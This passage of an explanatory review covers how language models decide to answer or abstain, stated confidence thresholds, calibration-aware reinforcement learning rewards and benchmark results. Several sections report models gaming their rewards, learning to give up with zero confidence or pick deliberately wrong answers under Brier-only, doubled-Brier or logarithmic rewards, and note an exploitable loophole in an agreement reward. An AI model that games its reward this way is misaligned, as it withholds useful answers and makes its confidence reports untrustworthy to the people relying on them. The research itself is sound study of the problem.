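The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raises every model's score when the penalty is applied. Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself, since the safeguard also helped when Kalai and colleagues applied the penalty without telling the models. Even without the safeguard, telling the models about the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

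The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less realistic. Their scoring also does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess". A more serious problem is that a model may abstain more often regardless of what the threshold is.

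Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less, when it should have made them abstain more.

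Moon tested whether the models failed because they lacked an estimate of how likely they were to be right, by telling them the probability that their answer was correct and asking whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. They scored somewhat higher, 0.18, when the prompt gave only the probabilities and the rule, with no question. So at least some of the models could apply the rule in the abstract but largely failed to apply it to their own answers.

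This weakens the case for stated thresholds as a quick fix, but it does not refute the argument about incentives, because developers had not selected these models for their scores under such rules. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, but too weakly. Training might strengthen the response, but the evidence is mixed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Training can therefore make a model more cautious, but it is harder to make the model adjust its caution on request. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training,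 although it should have answered more questions at the lower threshold.

### Signals that fail to stop an answer

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that one of the company's Claude models had a "can't answer" circuit that was active by default, and that recognising a familiar name could switch it off. This is useful when the model knows the answer. But the model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact asked about, and it may then answer anyway.

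In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to answer or abstain in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

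The researchers then identified the parts of each model that most affected whether it answered or abstained, typically about 5% of its components. Parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while parts that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the abstaining parts by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about a third. But it also raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32% to 41.5%, so it mostly made them more cautious about answering any question.

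A small classifier that read the activity of these parts made the right choice on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the models' own leanings, and wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. The models therefore contained useful information that they did not fully use. These experiments concern questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, so they do not show that a model has a similar signal when it misremembers a fact.

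*AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions* (2025) also covers such questions, including some that ask about the future, rest on a false premise or leave out essential context. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this and similar evaluations show that even frontier models do not abstain reliably, and that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem. One would expect this if reasoning training rewards only correct final answers.

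### How often current models abstain

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts a penalty on wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no access to search, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right, including abstentions and partly correct answers. Two invented models with 100 questions each show how the measures differ:

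| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30/40 = 75% |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10/50 = 20% |

Model A knows more, but Model B has the better net score because it usually abstains when it does not know.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, which used the original questions, with a score of 44. By 1 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the change of questions does not explain the improvement.

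A model can raise its net score by knowing more or by better judging when to abstain. The table below separates the two. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | ≈31% | 4.8 | 48% |
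| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | ≈24% | 43 | ≈73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | ≈22% | 46 | ≈69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 54 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored high because it got many questions right. It gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus overall, but when it did not get a question right, it was more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right and still scored higher, because it rarely gave a wrong answer. Hallucination rates already differed widely at launch, when GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had a rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%. Developers all face much the same accuracy benchmarks, so they evidently have considerable room to train models that abstain despite the pressure to guess.

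A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the original questions was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model that got 5% of questions right, 1% wrong and abstained on the rest would have about the same rate but be of little use. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right at launch and, despite its low rate, gave more wrong answers than right ones. A strong model can also have a high rate. One that got 90% right, 8% wrong and abstained on 2% would have a hallucination rate of 80%, because it gave wrong answers to 8 of every 10 questions it did not get right.

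The net score's penalty of 1 point corresponds to t = 0.5, so it rewards answering whenever a model is more than 50% confident. That threshold is too low for a question about a drug dose and may be too high for a pub quiz. With a penalty of 3, Model A would score −30 and Model B 20, but with no penalty Model A would score higher. The prompt also does not state the penalty, so a model that answered only when it was 90% sure would lose points for caution that some users would want. The test would not show whether that model would have answered more freely if asked.

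## Can training make stated confidence reliable?

The simplest way to get a confidence rating from a model is to ask for one. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that when chatbots trained on human feedback wrote out their confidence, it was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. Those probabilities are a weak standard of comparison, because this kind of training distorts them.

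Newer small models are still very overconfident when simply asked how confident they are. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, asked three open models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 30% of a set of factual questions right, with an average confidence of 76%. The older Qwen 2.5 3B got 25% of a set of maths problems right, with an average confidence of 95%. With a different prompt and output format, it got 56% right, still with an average confidence of 95%.

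### Adding calibration to the reward

Lin and colleagues had taught GPT-3 to state its confidence by training it on examples with target numbers. Reinforcement learning instead lets a model produce its own answers and rewards the better ones. The usual reward depends only on correctness, so it encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence p after each answer, and they subtract the squared error of that confidence:

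reward = correct − (p − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64. A wrong answer at 10% confidence earns only −0.01.

One might worry that a model would learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence, since this reduces the calibration penalty to zero. But suppose an answer has a probability q of being correct. Using the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, the expected reward is

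q − [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²] = q² − (p − q)²

The model scores highest on average when its stated confidence p equals q, the probability that its answer is correct. Its average score is then q². Since q² rises with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average if the model reports 10%, while a deliberately wrong answer scores 0.

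Not every proper scoring rule works this way. With a logarithmic penalty, a correct answer earns 1 + ln p and a wrong one earns ln(1 − p). An honest attempt with a 10% chance of success then earns

0.1 × (1 + ln 0.1) + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.23

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores ln 1 = 0, which is higher than the expected score for a genuine attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Reporting confidence honestly is still best for any given answer, but the model now has a reason to choose a worse answer.

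Damani and colleagues proved that, as a general condition for avoiding this, the penalty on a correct answer must not exceed the penalty on a wrong answer given with the same confidence by more than the bonus for being correct. With the Brier penalty, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1. With the logarithmic penalty, the difference grows without limit as p approaches zero.

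They demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right. When trained with the Brier penalty, it got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02.

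### Results on questions and maths

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to detect when information was missing. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. The last three columns are averages over those six datasets and show how well the training works under distribution shift, when questions are unlike those in training.

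| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training for correctness alone made the stated confidence useless. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and got 63% right would have an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which are the figures in the table. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It also did slightly better than a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first one's answers.

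Calibration improved more than discrimination. The trained model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while stating 62.1% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.235. On the other datasets, the average calibration error was still 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge leaves a lot of room for improvement. Results on a single dataset can also mislead. On CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% right, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated because it was nearly always 85–100% confident.

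Most of the improvement came from the Brier penalty in the reward, rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that the trained model wrote before giving a number. The model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On maths, the Brier penalty reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier had the same ECE but better discrimination (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). The combined reward matched the classifier's discrimination only after Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written with the help of DeepSeek-R1. That version got 43.8% right on other subjects, compared with 50.9% without the extra examples. It often found the right answer in its reasoning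 and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### Comparing reward functions

Tan and colleagues compared a wider range of rewards. The table gives some of their results for Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained and tested the model separately on BigMath, a set of maths problems, and on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. As before, p is the stated confidence.

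| Reward | If correct | If wrong | BigMath accuracy | ECE | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 67.4% | 0.317 | 42.0% | 0.551 |
| Brier only | −(1 − p)² | −p² | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.005 |
| Correctness and Brier | 1 − (1 − p)² | −p² | 66.8% | 0.024 | 41.7% | 0.064 |
| Correctness and double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − p)² | −2p² | 67.1% | 0.039 | 28.6% | 0.041 |
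| Correctness and logarithm | 1 + ln p | ln(1 − p) | 63.4% | 0.083 | 9.5% | 0.024 |
| Hybrid | p | p + ln(1 − p) | 66.8% | 0.047 | 40.1% | 0.050 |

Rewarding the Brier score alone made the model almost perfectly calibrated, but it gave almost no correct answers because it learned to give up and report zero confidence. The logarithmic reward had a similar but more selective effect. On HotpotQA it beat the combined Brier reward on ECE, on the Brier score (0.042 against 0.204) and on AUROC (0.968 against 0.747), but the model answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. Saying "Unknown" with zero confidence is easy to calibrate and to distinguish from a correct answer. These measures are therefore informative about a trained model only if its accuracy is reported too.

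Doubling the Brier penalty makes giving up worthwhile whenever the chance of success is below 50%. In one batch at the end of this training, the model answered one question in all eight attempts, with a confidence of 60 or 70. It gave up on another question in six of eight attempts, and on a third in all eight.

Tan and colleagues call this behaviour "confidence reward hacking", but whether it is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A test with a penalty of 1 for errors rewards a model for declining to answer when its confidence is below 50%. Some of these questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so "Unknown" could be a reasonable reply. However, a best guess labelled 30% gives the user more information than "Unknown", and the user can still ignore it. Tan and colleagues leave open which response is better when information is missing.

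The rewards that avoid this problem are closely related to the stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. They can be derived by grading one answer on many versions of a test, each with a different threshold t. A model that states a confidence of p counts as answering every version with a threshold below p and abstaining on the rest. Each version applies Kalai and colleagues' penalty of t/(1 − t) to wrong answers. Averaging the scores equally over all thresholds gives the hybrid reward in the table. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds count for more, gives the combination of correctness and Brier. Tan and colleagues proved that averages of this kind never give a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

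A single well-calibrated confidence score can therefore replace a series of instructions about when to abstain. Users can apply their own threshold to the score instead of relying on the model to follow one, which Moon found that small models largely failed to do.

These proofs show which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not find it. On DeepMath-103K, a harder set of maths problems, Qwen 2.5 3B got 42.4% right with the correctness-only reward and 40.6% with the combined Brier reward, but only 26.4% with the hybrid. Tan and colleagues suggest that severe penalties for overconfidence early in training favour low-confidence answers. Those answers are correct less often, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

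A model does not always exploit a loophole in its reward. Damani and colleagues trained their larger model with the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA, and it still got 59.5% right. On the hardest DeepMath questions, Qwen 3 4B got 72% right with the logarithmic reward and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.061, while the combined Brier reward gave 66% and 0.070. The Brier score alone gave an ECE of 0.009 but only 0.6% accuracy. The Qwen 3 results are hard to interpret because many of the model's replies were badly formatted, including more than half of those from the version rewarded only for correctness.

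### Is the number stable?

A trained confidence rating might depend on chance or on the wording of the answer. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with the combined Brier reward and found that it gave inconsistent ratings to responses that expressed the same answer. By contrast, Damani and colleagues had found that their own model's ratings usually varied little when it analysed the same answer repeatedly, and that averaging several ratings improved calibration only modestly. But on unfamiliar datasets, its ratings for mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

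A model can also get stuck on one confidence score during training. In some of Tan and colleagues' training runs, Qwen 2.5 3B's average confidence stayed at about 10 out of 100 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. The model's written analysis often expressed high confidence, so it had probably begun to use a scale from 0 to 10. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs.

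Yu and colleagues avoid stated numbers altogether. Their method samples several answers to each question and uses the agreement between them as the measure of confidence. During training, it rewards correct answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. If a is the share of the other samples that agree with an answer, the reward is

correct answer: 1 + λa
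wrong answer: λ(1 − a)

where λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose that four of eight samples give the correct answer, three share one wrong answer and the last gives a different wrong answer. With λ = 1, each correct answer earns 1 + 3/7 ≈ 1.43. The three matching wrong answers earn 1 − 2/7 ≈ 0.71 each, and the isolated one earns 1. The aim is to prevent the consistent errors that Yax and colleagues found hard for models to detect.

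After training, the method samples 16 answers, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are across the groups. The confidence is e^(−entropy), so it is 100% if all the answers agree and 50% if they split evenly between two meanings. The table shows averages over four question datasets, three of which were not used in training.

| Method | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
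|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, agreement of 16 answers | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Correctness and Brier, stated number | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.199 | 0.703 | 0.184 | 0.675 |
| Agreement reward, agreement of 16 answers | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

The agreement reward did best on both measures. Yu and colleagues also conclude that the Brier reward pushes models towards a nearly constant confidence, since it gave a lower AUROC than no training. That comparison is uneven, because the untrained models' confidence came from 16 answers and the trained models' from one. Damani and colleagues also found an AUROC of about 0.7 after training, well above the 0.54 for the number their untrained model stated. Training thus seems to improve the stated number considerably, but not enough to match the information in repeated samples.

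The agreement reward also has a loophole, because it can give scattered wrong answers a higher score than correct ones on questions the model rarely gets right. When λ reaches 1.2, a wrong answer that only one of the eight samples gives scores 1.2. A correct answer scores 1 if one sample gives it and about 1.17 if two do. In these experiments, average accuracy still stayed within two percentage points of correctness-only training, although Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA was 27.0% instead of 30.8%.

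Measuring agreement also requires another model to identify which answers mean the same thing, which can take 120 comparisons for 16 answers. Counting shared words takes much less computation and gave similar calibration, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially when the answers were full sentences. Users see the resulting confidence only if the surrounding software displays it.

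### From short answers to long text

A single confidence number is often not enough, even for a short answer. A doctor seeing a patient with a fever and a cough wants to know the plausible diagnoses and how likely each one is. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the combined Brier reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model gave 40% to tuberculosis, 30% to pneumonia and 30% to bronchitis. For questions with a single correct answer, the training also encourages confidences that add up to no more than 100%.

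On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be correct, sets of three answers from this model contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But training for a broad list can evidently make the top answer worse, since this model's first choice was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the other model.

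Longer texts are harder because they mix claims of very different reliability. If a biography contains ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. A reader can't tell from either figure which claim to check. One option is to give each sentence its own confidence rating. Tan and colleagues describe a way to train this in *LoVeC* (2026), using a logarithmic reward that depends on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. But a percentage after every sentence makes a text tiresome to read, and a reader may need to combine several sentences to answer a question.

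In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues define a text as calibrated if it lets its readers make calibrated forecasts. They first trained Llama 2 7B to write passages that express confidence with phrases such as "I am certain that" or with probability estimates. They then used reinforcement learning to reward passages that helped a reader give calibrated answers to related questions, which left the model free to choose where and how to hedge. In both automated and human evaluations, its texts were better calibrated than those of models trained for factual accuracy, and comparably accurate.

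This target makes the result depend on how readers interpret text, which differs from how a formula scores it. In the 2025 paper *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people were better at estimating the answers' accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.
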